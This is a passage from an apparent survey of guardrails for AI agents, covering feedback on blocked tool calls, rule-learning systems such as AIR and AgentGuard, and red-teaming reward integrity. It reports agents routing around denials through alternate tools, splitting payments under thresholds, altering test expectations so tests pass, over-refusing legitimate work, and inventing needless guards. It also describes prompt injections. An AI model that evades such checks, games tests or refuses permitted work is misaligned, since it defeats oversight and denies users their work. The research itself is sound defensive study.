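An agent can also fail without breaking any rule. The invoice agent might not check whether it has already paid an invoice, or it might send the date in the wrong format. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether in-task feedback helps with such mistakes. Its benchmark has 580 scenarios about work such as email, calendars and customer service. In about a third of them, the tools return problematic output, such as an error, incomplete data or a prompt injection.

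Failures were sorted into five types. An agent may choose the wrong tool, give a tool invalid or missing arguments, omit a necessary call, repeat a useless call, or make calls in the wrong order. Omitting a necessary call was the most common failure in most of the models, and it accounted for 46% of failures by Claude Opus 4.5 on the LlamaIndex agent framework. Making calls in the wrong order was the rarest in every model.

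Naik and colleagues built three guardrails that run before each tool call. One checks the arguments, another looks for necessary calls that the agent has skipped, and the last looks for irrelevant or repeated calls. They call the guardrails "rule-based", but all three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether there is a problem. If any of them finds one, the agent receives their combined criticism and can revise its plan up to twice. If a problem remains after that, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

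With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes (19.9%) and 2 of 429 successes into failures (0.5%). The experiment did not test retries without feedback, so some of the 30 may have succeeded only because the agent ran again. But random variation between runs should break about as many successes as it repairs failures, so a split of 30 to 2 is good evidence that the guardrails helped. Across six models, the guardrails raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, while adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt changed the score by between −0.3 and 5.5 points.

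Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the results, which may favour guardrails that use its judgement. Its grades matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Four-fifths of the failures remained, possibly because the guardrail runs before tool calls. It can detect a skipped step when the agent makes its next call, but not when the agent stops calling tools and writes its final answer.

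### Choosing between revision and refusal

Feedback is useful only if the task has a legitimate part that the agent can still complete. An agent should abandon a request to defraud a supplier, but if a planted instruction has diverted it from paying a genuine invoice, it should ignore the instruction and pay the invoice. A guardrail that can only allow or block actions treats both cases the same way.

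*ToolSafe* (2026) reports that halting an agent on detecting an attack cost it legitimate tasks, while returning the guardrail's analysis improved both safety and task completion. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, went further and trained a guardrail to decide when revision is appropriate. Their system, TRIAD, inspects each proposed tool call together with the agent's plan and gives one of three verdicts:

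1. "Proceed" lets the call run.
2. "Update" returns a written analysis to the agent, which revises its plan and submits it for another check.
3. "Refuse" tells the agent to decline the request and ends the task.

The agent gets at most three attempts at an update. 93% of updates led to a "proceed" or "refuse" verdict at the next check.

To train the guardrail, Tri-Guard, the researchers ran agents on 5,288 tasks. They labelled a run "update" if an injection had diverted a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the agent had carried out a harmful request. GPT-5.4 wrote an analysis of each run, and the researchers discarded any analysis whose verdict disagreed with the label. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the rest.

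The table gives average results for four agents on Agent Security Bench, a set of short tasks with planted instructions.

| Guardrail | Direct attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.4% | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| TRIAD with the untrained model | 5.6% | 26.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 13.0% | 64.5% | 7.8% | 72.7% |

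The untrained model had the same three verdicts available but mostly refused. Training more than doubled both the number of completed tasks and the success rate of direct attacks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. A company might accept it for an agent that drafts letters, but probably not for one that pays invoices.

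The comparison changes the guardrail's verdicts and its explanations at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The attacks were also fixed texts that bluntly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. A subtler attacker might do better, especially one who could see the guardrail's analysis.

### Repairing a call without the model

Explanations still leave the agent to find the correction, and LeanGuard can sometimes find it instead. For a denied call with arguments x, Sankar and colleagues define a repair as new arguments x′ for which

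EditOK(x, x′) ∧ (the policy allows the call with x′).

EditOK specifies which changes preserve the user's intent. The software tries up to 32 candidate changes in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove meets both conditions. For example, if an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and proposes spending 70 more, the software can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

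The researchers ran this search on 1,613 recorded denials. Only 252 were of a kind that different arguments could fix. The others required a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or had no fix because the action was forbidden or already done. The software proved a repair for 88 of the 252, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the repair was to send the refund to the order's original payment method.

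Proved repairs therefore covered about 5% of all denials. The search took place after the episodes had ended, so no agent received a repair, and the effect of repairs on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those 22, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that found the correction may have been more capable or had easier tasks.

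The proof guarantees that the policy allows the new call, but whether the user would want that call depends on EditOK. Cutting a £12,000 payment to £10,000 would satisfy the daily cap, but the supplier might treat the shortfall as a breach of contract. Automatic repair seems best suited to values that the company's records determine, such as a supplier's account number.

### When an explanation helps to evade the rule

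A reason for a denial also gives the agent information about what the guardrail would allow. If the invoice agent learns that payments above £3,000 need a manager's confirmation, it might split a £4,000 payment into two payments of £2,000. It could do this without malicious intent, because splitting the payment looks like a way to finish the task.

In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents work around a blocked action when no attacker is involved. In each of their 43 scenarios, a policy denied the agent's first tool call, but a second tool could achieve the same forbidden result. When the denial message stated only the policy, nine models used the second tool in 3% to 30% of runs. The researchers then added a sentence pointing to the other tool, like those developers write to help agents recover from technical faults. With this addition, seven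 of the nine models achieved the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs.

The advice did much more damage than the reason. On four models, removing the advice from denials but keeping it in messages about real faults cut the bypass rate for high-risk actions from 63% to 18%, while recovery from faults fell only from 83% to 82%. Lian and colleagues then had the software record each forbidden result and refuse any later call that would produce it, which reduced the bypass rate to zero. The test software could already recognise every such result, which a real guardrail may not be able to do. Split payments are fairly easy to recognise, since the company can apply the £3,000 threshold to the total paid on an invoice.

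Advice can also discourage further attempts. In an example of structured feedback from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the message explains that an email would expose sensitive data and tells the agent not to write to external addresses. LeanGuard's hints instead state a requirement that the agent has to meet, and the gate checks the revised call. The judge that looked for breaches of the full policy flagged 5.6% of episodes with bare denials and 6.5% with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). In the RAIL Guard experiment, none of the 31 revisions switched to another unsafe call, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

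Unlike those tests, *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) included an attacker that read the explanations. The attacker, a language model, saw every message from the guardrail and could alter both the tool results and the user's messages before they reached the agent. The guardrail had a separate, authentic copy of the user's request. The attacker had five attempts at each of 474 scenarios, and the table counts an attack or task as successful if any attempt succeeded.

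| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations, following written instructions | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanations and decisions learned against an attacker | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The third guardrail's instructions already prohibited it from revealing how it detected attacks or suggesting steps an attacker could fake. Explaining denials still raised attack success by 9 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance with this many scenarios, and raised task completion by only 1.5 points. Some of the increase in attack success may not come from the attacker reading the explanations, since they also raised attack success on AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed, from 1.2% to 2.7%.

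The last guardrail used written lessons from practice against an attacker that was also improving. To separate the effect of better decisions from that of better messages, Man and colleagues ran a stronger guardrail model with the learned decisions and changed only what it told the agent when it blocked an action. With a fixed refusal, 22.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 60.1% of its legitimate tasks. With learned explanations, 22.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 86.1% of its legitimate tasks. This is the best evidence that an explanation can help the agent without helping the attacker. However, it comes from a single training run, and an attacker trained against the finished guardrail might find weaknesses that this one missed.

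The paper's example of a rent payment shows what a safe explanation contains. The user asks the agent to adjust the payment after reading the landlord's notice, but an instruction planted in the notice changes the recipient. If the guardrail's explanation is that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. If the explanation is that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient, the agent can correct the payment without the attacker learning a condition that a forgery would satisfy.

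A guardrail can still block most attacks when attackers know it in detail. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tested a system that permits only a list of approved purposes. Attackers who had the exact list did better than those who knew only the design or the underlying model, but the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable of them. The invoice company can safely tell its agent that an account is not on the supplier list, as long as neither the agent nor anyone writing to it can change the list. It should be more careful about revealing why a judge found an invoice suspicious, since a forger could use those reasons to write a more convincing one.

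## Experiments that turn recorded failures into new guardrails

In-task feedback may fix one payment, but the next run can fail in the same way because the guardrail hasn't changed. Design feedback uses failures recorded in past runs or tests to change the guardrails for future runs. Anthropic's redesigns after human red-teaming are one example. Several recent experiments test ways to make this process routine, and in some of them language models do most of the work.

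### The steps of the cycle

Suppose a supplier sends the same £2,000 invoice twice, the second time with a new invoice number, and the invoice agent pays both. The account is on the supplier list, the total is under the daily cap and neither payment needs a manager's confirmation, so every layer allows them. Once the company notices the overpayment, it could respond in eight steps:

1. Record the run. The company saves the request, both invoices, the tool calls and their results, and each layer's verdict, noting any layer that did not run.
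2. Label the failure. Someone decides that the outcome was wrong and which action made it wrong, in this case the second payment.
3. Trace the failure to a layer. The judge reads only the current run and had no information about the first payment. The rule layer could consult the ledger but had no rule about duplicates, so the gap is there.
4. Propose a change. A new rule could hold any payment that matches the supplier and amount of another payment in the past 30 days.
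5. Test the change on held-out cases, which nobody used to write it. The harmful cases are other double payments. The harmless ones should include rent, because payments on 1 February and 1 March are usually 28 days apart and the rule would stop the second.
6. Release the rule, at first only to log what it would have blocked.
7. Watch it. People check a sample of the payments it stops and a sample of those it allows.
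8. Retire it when it stops being useful, for example because new accounting software rejects duplicates itself.

The harmless half of step 5 is easy to skip, but without it a rule that blocks every payment would get a perfect score.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, describe a similar cycle with four steps: plan the evaluation, write test cases, evaluate the agent before and after release, and use the results to improve it. They want developers to examine intermediate steps as well as final results, since a success rate alone does not show which component failed. Some improvements happen while the agent runs, such as switching to another tool after repeated errors. Developers change guardrails during redevelopment, for example by tightening a content filter or adding a safety rule for a particular field.

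The eight steps above divide this process more finely. They also ask developers to separate the failures that inspired a fix from those that test it, and they include a step for retiring a guardrail. Xia and colleagues use logs of past failures to improve the test cases, but their process includes neither.

Their literature review suggests that researchers often evaluate agents without using the results to improve the design. Only 39 of 134 academic sources (29%) reported using results this way, compared with 22 of 27 tools and other industry sources. Only nine of the academic sources evaluated agents after deployment or continuously.

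The process model has had little testing. Xia and colleagues applied it to an assistant for Australian tax professionals and adjusted the guardrails on document retrieval to prevent leaks of sensitive or outdated information, but they did not report leak rates before and after the change. Their project covered offline tests and simulated pilots but not full deployment, so evaluation in live use is still only proposed, and the claim that the whole cycle makes agents safer is unproven. They also compared the model with published advice from practitioners, which shows that companies recommend similar steps but not that the steps work. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) gives more advice of this kind, recommending that results from both normal and adversarial runs be used to tune guardrails.

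### From one incident to a blocking rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates the steps between an incident and a new rule. Its method comes from computer security teams, which detect an incident, contain the damage, restore the system and then try to prevent a recurrence.

In their example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected working folder. AIR has a set of incident rules, each tied to a tool, and after every tool call it checks the rules for that tool. One of them describes this incident in plain English, and the agent's own model inspects the folder to decide whether the description fits. The response then has four parts:

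1. To contain the incident, the agent deletes the copied file.
2. To recover, it confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed in the folder.
3. AIR ends the original task.
4. The model uses the record of the incident to write a guardrail rule, which blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

The incident rule detects harm after it has happened, while the new rule checks the agent's plan before each step and can block the tool call. However, the new rule would also block copies of harmless system settings, which a report on the configuration might need, and it would not stop the agent from copying a private key from the user's own folder.

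AIR cannot detect a kind of failure that nobody foresaw, because someone has to write the incident rule first. It would detect the invoice agent's double payment only if the company had already listed double payments as incidents. It learns which plans lead to listed incidents.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a web-browsing agent, all running GPT-5. The table totals their results by category and gives percentages as shares of all incidents. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked.

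| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 reversible cases | 535 (94%) |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR's detection was worst for a coding bug in which the program fails to handle unexpected cases, where it detected only 19 of 30 incidents. Xiao and colleagues say this is because the agent often did not produce the bug, but that is hard to reconcile with counting all 30 runs as incidents.

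AIR took between 36 and 94 seconds on average to write a rule, depending on the agent. The last column of the table measures whether the rule prevents the same incident in future runs. This is a useful minimum test, but a rule that describes only that one incident could pass it.

### From 461 failures to 15 rules

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) looked for patterns across many failures instead of writing a rule after each one. They started with 642 recorded failures by coding agents on 382 tasks. They used 461 failures from 282 tasks to write the rules and kept the other 100 tasks for testing. Dividing the data by task matters because two failures in the same task can be nearly identical.

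Each record already identified one wrong action. For example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. A test fails because of the bug, and the agent changes the result that the test expects. The test now passes, but the bug remains and the test can no longer reveal it. AgentGuard summarises the context, the action, its outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of work, then turns the summary into a rule with five fields:

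- When: the user wants the source code fixed, and a test has exposed the bug.
- DoNot: alter the expected result so that the test passes.
- Unless: the user has explicitly asked for a correction to the test.
- Instead: repair the code and run the test again.
- ApplyAt: changes to the project and checks of the result.

The "Unless" field limits false alarms, and the "Instead" field gives the agent a legitimate way to finish the task. For example, a rule about double payments could tell the agent not to pay the same supplier the same amount twice in 30 days unless the contract sets a regular payment, such as rent. If the rule blocks a payment, the agent would ask a manager instead.

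AgentGuard next merges rules that restrict the same decision under equivalent conditions. A general rule can replace a specific one only if it covers the same cases without restricting additional legitimate work. This reduced the 461 findings to 15 rules in five groups, such as running commands and changing files. The agent loads only the rules relevant to its current instruction, which keeps the prompt short.

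However, the rules are only instructions to the agent. They do not intercept tool calls or change permissions, so an agent can break them, as Replit's agent broke the code freeze. They become guardrails in the strict sense only if separate software enforces them. Code could block all edits to test files unless the user permits them, but deciding whether an edit is meant to hide a bug would probably require a judge.

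### Do the rules work on other tasks?

Xiao and colleagues tested whether AIR's rules protect against related incidents in other tasks. They sampled a set of risky tasks for each agent and ran each set three times. The first round started with no blocking rules, and each later round used the rules written so far. After any new incident, AIR could add a rule or refine an existing one.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
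|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 100 tasks | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot, 100 tasks | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser, 50 tasks | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

They conclude that the rules generalise beyond individual tasks. The coding results give this some support, because nine rules stopped more than 50 incidents, so some rules must have covered several tasks. The evidence from the browser agent is weaker, with six rules for nine incidents. More importantly, all three rounds used the same tasks, so AIR could base its rules on the same incidents it then had to prevent. The experiment therefore does not show how well the rules work on new tasks.

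Dai and Wang tested AgentGuard on new tasks. They ran Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 100 held-out tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task had several steps, one of which contained a trap: an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. The agent had to handle the trap properly and complete any legitimate work that was still possible.

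| Outcome | Without rules | With rules | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal action somewhere in the run | 69.0% | 26.7% | −51.7 to −33.0 |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% | +28.3 to +47.0 |
| All feasible legitimate work done | 49.0% | 42.0% | −17.0 to +3.0 |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% | +12.7 to +26.7 |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% | +5.3 to +21.7 |

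Abnormal actions include exceeding the task's scope, damaging the project and supporting a false report. Over-refusal means refusing or abandoning legitimate work that the agent could safely have done. For full success, an agent must avoid abnormal actions, respond correctly to the trap and complete all the feasible legitimate work. The rules added only 2.5% to the average cost of a run. This experiment provides the best evidence of the group that lessons from old failures can help with new tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

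Three reviewers judged all 600 runs and could tell which ones used the rules because the records included the rules' text. Their verdicts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement), but they could still have shared a bias if all three expected the rules to help. Removing the rules' text from the records before review would have reduced this risk.

The comparison also cannot show how much of any effect came from the lessons of the 461 failures and how much came from telling an agent to be careful, because the unguarded agent received no extra instructions. A third group, given a general list of good practices written without access to the failures, would show how much the records contributed.

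All the runs used one model and one code repository, Click, a Python library for command-line programs. The test tasks came from the same collection as the tasks the rules were based on, so they contained similar traps. Agents had already failed at every task in the collection, so 69% is not a typical rate of abnormal behaviour. A stronger model might avoid many of these mistakes without the rules and gain less from them.

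Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested transfer differently in *AGrail*. AGrail stores safety checks by the kind of action they apply to. When an agent proposes an action, one copy of a language model retrieves the checks for similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. A second copy carries out the checks, using software tools if needed, and deletes those it considers redundant or wrong. If the action fails a check, AGrail blocks it. For example, AGrail can check whether moving a file would overwrite another file.

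AGrail built its memory on part of a benchmark of safety rules for web agents and was then tested for accuracy on the rest. In the harder version, the test tasks came from different domains.

| Model and test tasks | No memory | Frozen memory | Memory that keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same domains | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new domains | 89.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
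| GPT-4o mini, same domains | 67.9% | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, new domains | 65.9% | 68.0% | 77.8% |

The frozen-memory results better reflect what happens when a company tests a set of rules and then releases it. Freezing the memory after it was built still improved accuracy by one to four points. A memory that kept changing did better, especially with the weaker model, but a company using one would be running checks it had never tested. When Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of the cases, accuracy varied by about eight points either way with GPT-4o mini but barely changed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

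### What the new rules do to harmless work

Xiao and colleagues checked AIR for false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, and found none. The household test was demanding because each safe task resembled a dangerous one. For example, one task was to put a potato in the microwave, and its dangerous counterpart was to put a fork in it. Even so, with only 50 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The browser test is weaker because the agent completed only 8 of the 35 tasks, and in the others it may have failed before reaching an action that could cause a false alarm.

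The tests also counted only the safe tasks that AIR mistook for incidents. This count measures errors in the incident rules, which developers had written by hand, but not how often the new blocking rules would stop a harmless plan. The coding agent was given no safe tasks, so the tests don't show how often the rule about system files would block harmless work. AIR slowed down harmless work by 44% for the robot and 40% for the browser agent.

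In 58 of 300 runs with AgentGuard's rules, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work that it could safely have done. Dai and Wang identify the main remaining problem as getting the agent to continue with the rest of the task after a rule applies. Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the interval includes a loss of up to 17 percentage points, so the loss may not be small.

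The reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each run. They credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 runs. In 100 of those, no legitimate work was lost, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing everything. The reviewers blamed the rules for lost work in 55 runs and for new abnormal actions in seven.

Every test task contained a trap, however, so the experiment does not show how the rules affect ordinary tasks, which could decide whether they are worth using. Suppose that one task in 20 contains a trap and the rules raise full success on those tasks by 13.3 points. A loss of 0.7 points on the other 19 would cancel the gain in the overall success rate. A company might still accept that trade, because preventing an agent from deleting a database is worth more than completing one extra task, but it would need to measure the loss first.

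AGrail's tests also included harmless actions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it allowed 95.6% of normal operating-system actions and 26 of 30 harmless web actions. With GPT-4o, it allowed the same share of operating-system actions but only 23 of the web actions. The same two models, when simply asked to judge the actions, allowed only 50% and 52% of the operating-system actions. AGrail seems much less prone to false alarms than a model simply asked to judge, but its memory may not explain all of the difference, because it also has tools and a different procedure.

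### Who approves a new rule

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026) of Microsoft studied coding agents on a platform with more than 35 services and kept people in charge of turning the agents' mistakes into rules. When a reviewer finds a mistake in an agent's code, the engineer who receives the comment decides whether the mistake could plausibly recur in a different context. If so, the engineer adds a rule to a shared instruction file that every agent loads at the start of a session. Changes to the file go through the team's usual code review, and each rule includes a record of the event that prompted it.

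The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks. Human reviewers prompted seven of the 18, automated review tools four, the system's own analysis four and production errors three. One rule requires the agent to register each new internal network client in a security policy. It was added after an agent forgot to do so. As with AgentGuard, the rules are instructions and nothing enforces them.

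Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of error and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures" after the rules were in place. They counted each later session once for every rule then in force, so the 74 exposures come from at most ten separate sessions and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some of those sessions may have involved no new code, so the errors could not have recurred in them. For any one kind of error, zero recurrences in ten sessions is compatible with a recurrence rate of up to 26%. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no comparison group.

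| System | What it stores | Who approves a new rule | Test of harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Plain-language rules that block plans | Nobody; the agent's model writes them and they take effect | 85 safe tasks, none for the coding agent |
| AgentGuard | 15 conditional instructions | No separate approver; each rule must meet four written criteria | Legitimate steps in tasks that also contain a trap |
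| AGrail | Safety checks filed by action | Two copies of a language model | Harmless computer and web actions |
| Accumulated behavioural rules | Instructions, coding standards and a checklist | An engineer, then the team's code review | None |

Only one of the four systems includes human approval, and it has the weakest measurements. None of them runs each proposed rule on harmless cases before adding it. AgentGuard comes closest, with a written criterion that a rule must not interfere with legitimate work.

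AIR's results suggest why approval matters. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 wrote the incident rules in place of developers. Some were too narrow, such as one that covered metal forks in microwaves but missed other dangerous objects. Others were so broad that they treated any use of a microwave as a possible fire hazard. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check and correct such rules. The same model writes AIR's blocking rules, so those seem to need the same review. Without it, a rule that is mistaken or based on a failure that never happened would apply to every later run.

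An approver also has to question the evidence behind a rule. AGrail receives no labels showing which of its past verdicts were wrong, so its memory depends on the models' own judgement. Attackers might exploit an automated system that turns reported failures into rules. For example, a dishonest supplier could report a competitor's genuine invoices as fraudulent, and the system might respond with a rule that blocks payments to the competitor. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the safety of the evidence behind guardrail updates as unresolved, and notes that each update can influence the evidence for later ones. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing new guardrails as executable tools and auditing them independently.

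### Keeping rules current

*AutoSpec* (2026) points out that a fixed rule can start to miss new hazards or block harmless work when an agent's model, tools or prompts change. It updates rules using the labels people create when they approve or reject an agent's actions.

Those labels are plentiful but may be unreliable. Most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved a clearly dangerous command, and a system that learned from their approvals would classify the command as safe. *LiSA* (2026) instead uses occasional user reports of failures, without retraining the guardrail. Users probably put more thought into these reports than into a routine click, but they report only the failures they notice.

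*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system, already in production, that searches live traffic for new jailbreaks and for kinds of harmful content that Sangfor's guardrail does not yet cover. It can adapt the guardrail to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threat scenarios. These figures do not measure how often the updated guardrail blocks harmless requests.

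Few of these systems do much to retire rules. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty add and refine rules but, on principle, do not remove them. Their file was still short, at about 6,250 tokens, but two of its rules had already conflicted. One required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain type after use, and another prohibited this for some network clients. The team narrowed the first rule. AGrail does delete checks, but only on the judgement of the model that runs them.

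The records that justified a rule can also help decide when to remove it. The invoice company could replay its old double payments with the duplicate rule switched off. If the new accounting software rejects all of them, the rule adds no protection in those cases and may still be delaying the rent. The company should keep the recorded payments as test cases even after removing the rule, because a later software update could bring the problem back.

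## Tests of the feedback loop: invented failures, false rewards and reused test sets

The duplicate-payment rule was written after a real overpayment. Suppose instead that the company asks a language model to find failures in the invoice agent's records and write rules to prevent them. The model sees £1,500 go to the same landlord every month, reports the payments as duplicates and proposes a rule to block the next one. The payments were correct, because the company owes rent every month. With the rule in place, the landlord wouldn't get paid, but the reported failures would stop. If the company keeps every rule after which reported failures stop, it will keep this one.

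### A guard for a violation that never occurs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested whether models invent failures in this way. They used a simple board game in which every recorded move carries a tag that marks it as legal or illegal. A model reads the records of twelve games, with four moves each, and chooses any combination of four guards, or none:

- P repairs a badly written move.
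- Q adds notes to the agent's view of the board and prevents no failures.
- R blocks moves that leave the board.
- S blocks a "special-rule violation".

In the code, S blocks only illegal castling, a special move borrowed from chess. The program that generates the games cannot produce castling moves, so they appear only if the researchers insert them. Fixed code then checks the records for each kind of failure. If a model chooses S for games without castling, this check identifies the error without needing a second model to evaluate the choice.

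Five models made 12 proposals each for three sets of games.

| Games shown to the model | Proposals that included S |
|---|---|
| Four illegal castling moves inserted | 60 of 60 |
| Every move legal, no square repeated | 0 of 60 |
| Every move legal, some games with a repeated square | 15 of 60 |

In the last group, the models typically justified S by citing a rule against playing the same square twice. The game has no such rule, and every move they cited was tagged "legal". Real board games restrict repeated positions and occupied squares, so the models had probably imported a rule from elsewhere.

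One model, glm-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 needless guards. A second model produced three, a third produced one, and the remaining two produced none. The 25% average therefore depends on which models the researchers chose. But glm-5.1 added a needless guard in 11 of 12 proposals with the repeated square and in none of 12 without it, so the effect in that model is hard to doubt. Three further models produced only two needless guards in 36 proposals, both from the same model.

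The phrase "special-rule violation" may have encouraged the mistake. To check, Wang and colleagues described S only as a guard for illegal moves that were neither badly written nor off the board, and disguised the inserted castling as an ordinary move with the tag "illegal". The models still chose S every time, so they could recognise a real violation without the hint. But the researchers did not try this wording on games where every move was legal, so the hint may still account for some of the 15.

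### Three conditions for a single proposal

Further tests changed one feature of the set-up at a time. They suggest that three conditions have to coincide before a model invents a failure in a single proposal:

1. The harmless pattern resembles a familiar rule. When the researchers planted a repeated square in four of the twelve games, models chose S in 13 of 60 proposals. Three equally regular patterns that match no common rule, such as moves along a diagonal, led to none in 180.
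2. The model doesn't know whether it has seen all the rules. One added sentence, which said that the tags covered every rule of the game, cut the count from 15 to zero.
3. The instructions presuppose failures. The original prompt described the records as "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. A neutral prompt, which asked for whatever guards the records warranted, also cut the count to zero.

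Zero in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The third condition also helps explain the mistake. The prompt gave the models a false premise, and some found an explanation that fitted it. A company could easily give a model the same false premise by sending it each week's records with a standing request to fix the failures, even in weeks without any. It would be safer to supply the full payment policy and ask first whether anything went wrong.

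### When accepted guards stay for good

Many automated systems work in rounds, so Wang and colleagues also ran a loop that gave a model four chances to propose additional guards. Accepted guards stayed permanently. The prompt no longer stated that the games had failed, and for the all-legal games it gave a score of 12 failure-free games out of 12. The researchers compared three rules for accepting a proposal, with 60 runs per rule.

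| A proposal is accepted if | Games | Runs with the needless guard after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Runs that kept both useful guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score does not fall | All legal | 1, 8, 10, 11 | – |
| The score rises | Some real failures | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 60 |
| Code confirms a failure that each guard removes | Some real failures | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60 |

The neutral prompt that had prevented the mistake in single proposals did not prevent it here. One model that had never chosen S in a single proposal added it in 5 of its 12 runs, while glm-5.1 added it in 5 runs instead of 11. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's role in the loop, which is only to add guards.

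Requiring a better score kept S out when a model proposed it alone. In two runs, however, a model proposed S together with the guards for badly written and off-board moves. The two useful guards raised the score from 8 to 12, so the loop accepted all three. Testing each guard separately would have prevented this.

Under the last acceptance rule, the model had to name, for each proposed guard, a game in which it would have removed a failure, and code checked the claim. No game contained illegal castling, so this rule was certain to reject S. It rejected neither of the useful guards, which is more informative. The rule needs a reliable way to confirm failures, which a company may have for overpayments but not for misleading emails.

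Accepted guards are never removed, so the risk of having accepted a needless one adds up over the rounds, as small miss rates do over a task. Under the first acceptance rule, the needless guard was accepted at 11 of 221 opportunities (5%), but the rate varied, with 1, 7, 2 and 1 new acceptances in the four rounds.

The needless guard did no damage in the game because it blocked only castling. This was largely because the models chose from a fixed menu of guards. They described S as a guard against repeated squares, and if they had written its code themselves, it would have blocked legal moves. AIR lets a model write its own blocking rules, so a rule written for an invented failure could stop real work.

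A version of the experiment with defences against prompt injection is closer to that situation, and it also shows how easily such tests go wrong. At first, models built a defence in 59 of 60 runs on supposedly attack-free data. Wang and colleagues then found that some of the texts were real injections, and that randomly pairing texts with tools had made others look suspicious. After they corrected both faults, models still built defences against nonexistent attacks in 12 of 60 runs (20%) when the texts contained words such as "password", and in 9 of 60 (15%) when the texts contained neutral words. The researchers rightly conclude that the security words made no detectable difference.

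### False wins for an automated attacker

Automated red-teaming can supply far more failures than a company would collect from incidents, but a judge usually decides which attacks count. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their attacker is a language model that writes 12 attacks for each of four goals in every round. A scorer rates how well the guarded system's response complied with the policy, from 0 to 1. The attacker's reward r is 1 minus that rating, and training adjusts it by comparing attacks on the same goal:

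adjusted reward = (r − mean of the 12 rewards) / (their standard deviation + 0.1)

Suppose 11 attacks each receive a reward of 0.1 and a twelfth receives 0.9 by mistake. The twelfth attack's adjusted reward is about 2.3, while each of the others gets about −0.2. Training then makes the wrongly rewarded attack more likely and the other 11 slightly less likely, even if one of them was close to a real weakness.

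The study examined two kinds of false win. The first arises in a task where the attacker has to hide a particular piece of personal data, such as a name, from a detector. If the attack leaves the name out or changes it, the detector correctly finds nothing, but a poorly designed reward would count this as evasion. The second occurs when the judge counts a violation of a different policy as a success. For example, an attacker might try to extract a confidential credit limit, and the system might refuse but give inappropriate investment advice. That may be a real failure, but it should be recorded under the policy on investment advice. A company that records it under the original goal could tighten the wrong guardrail.

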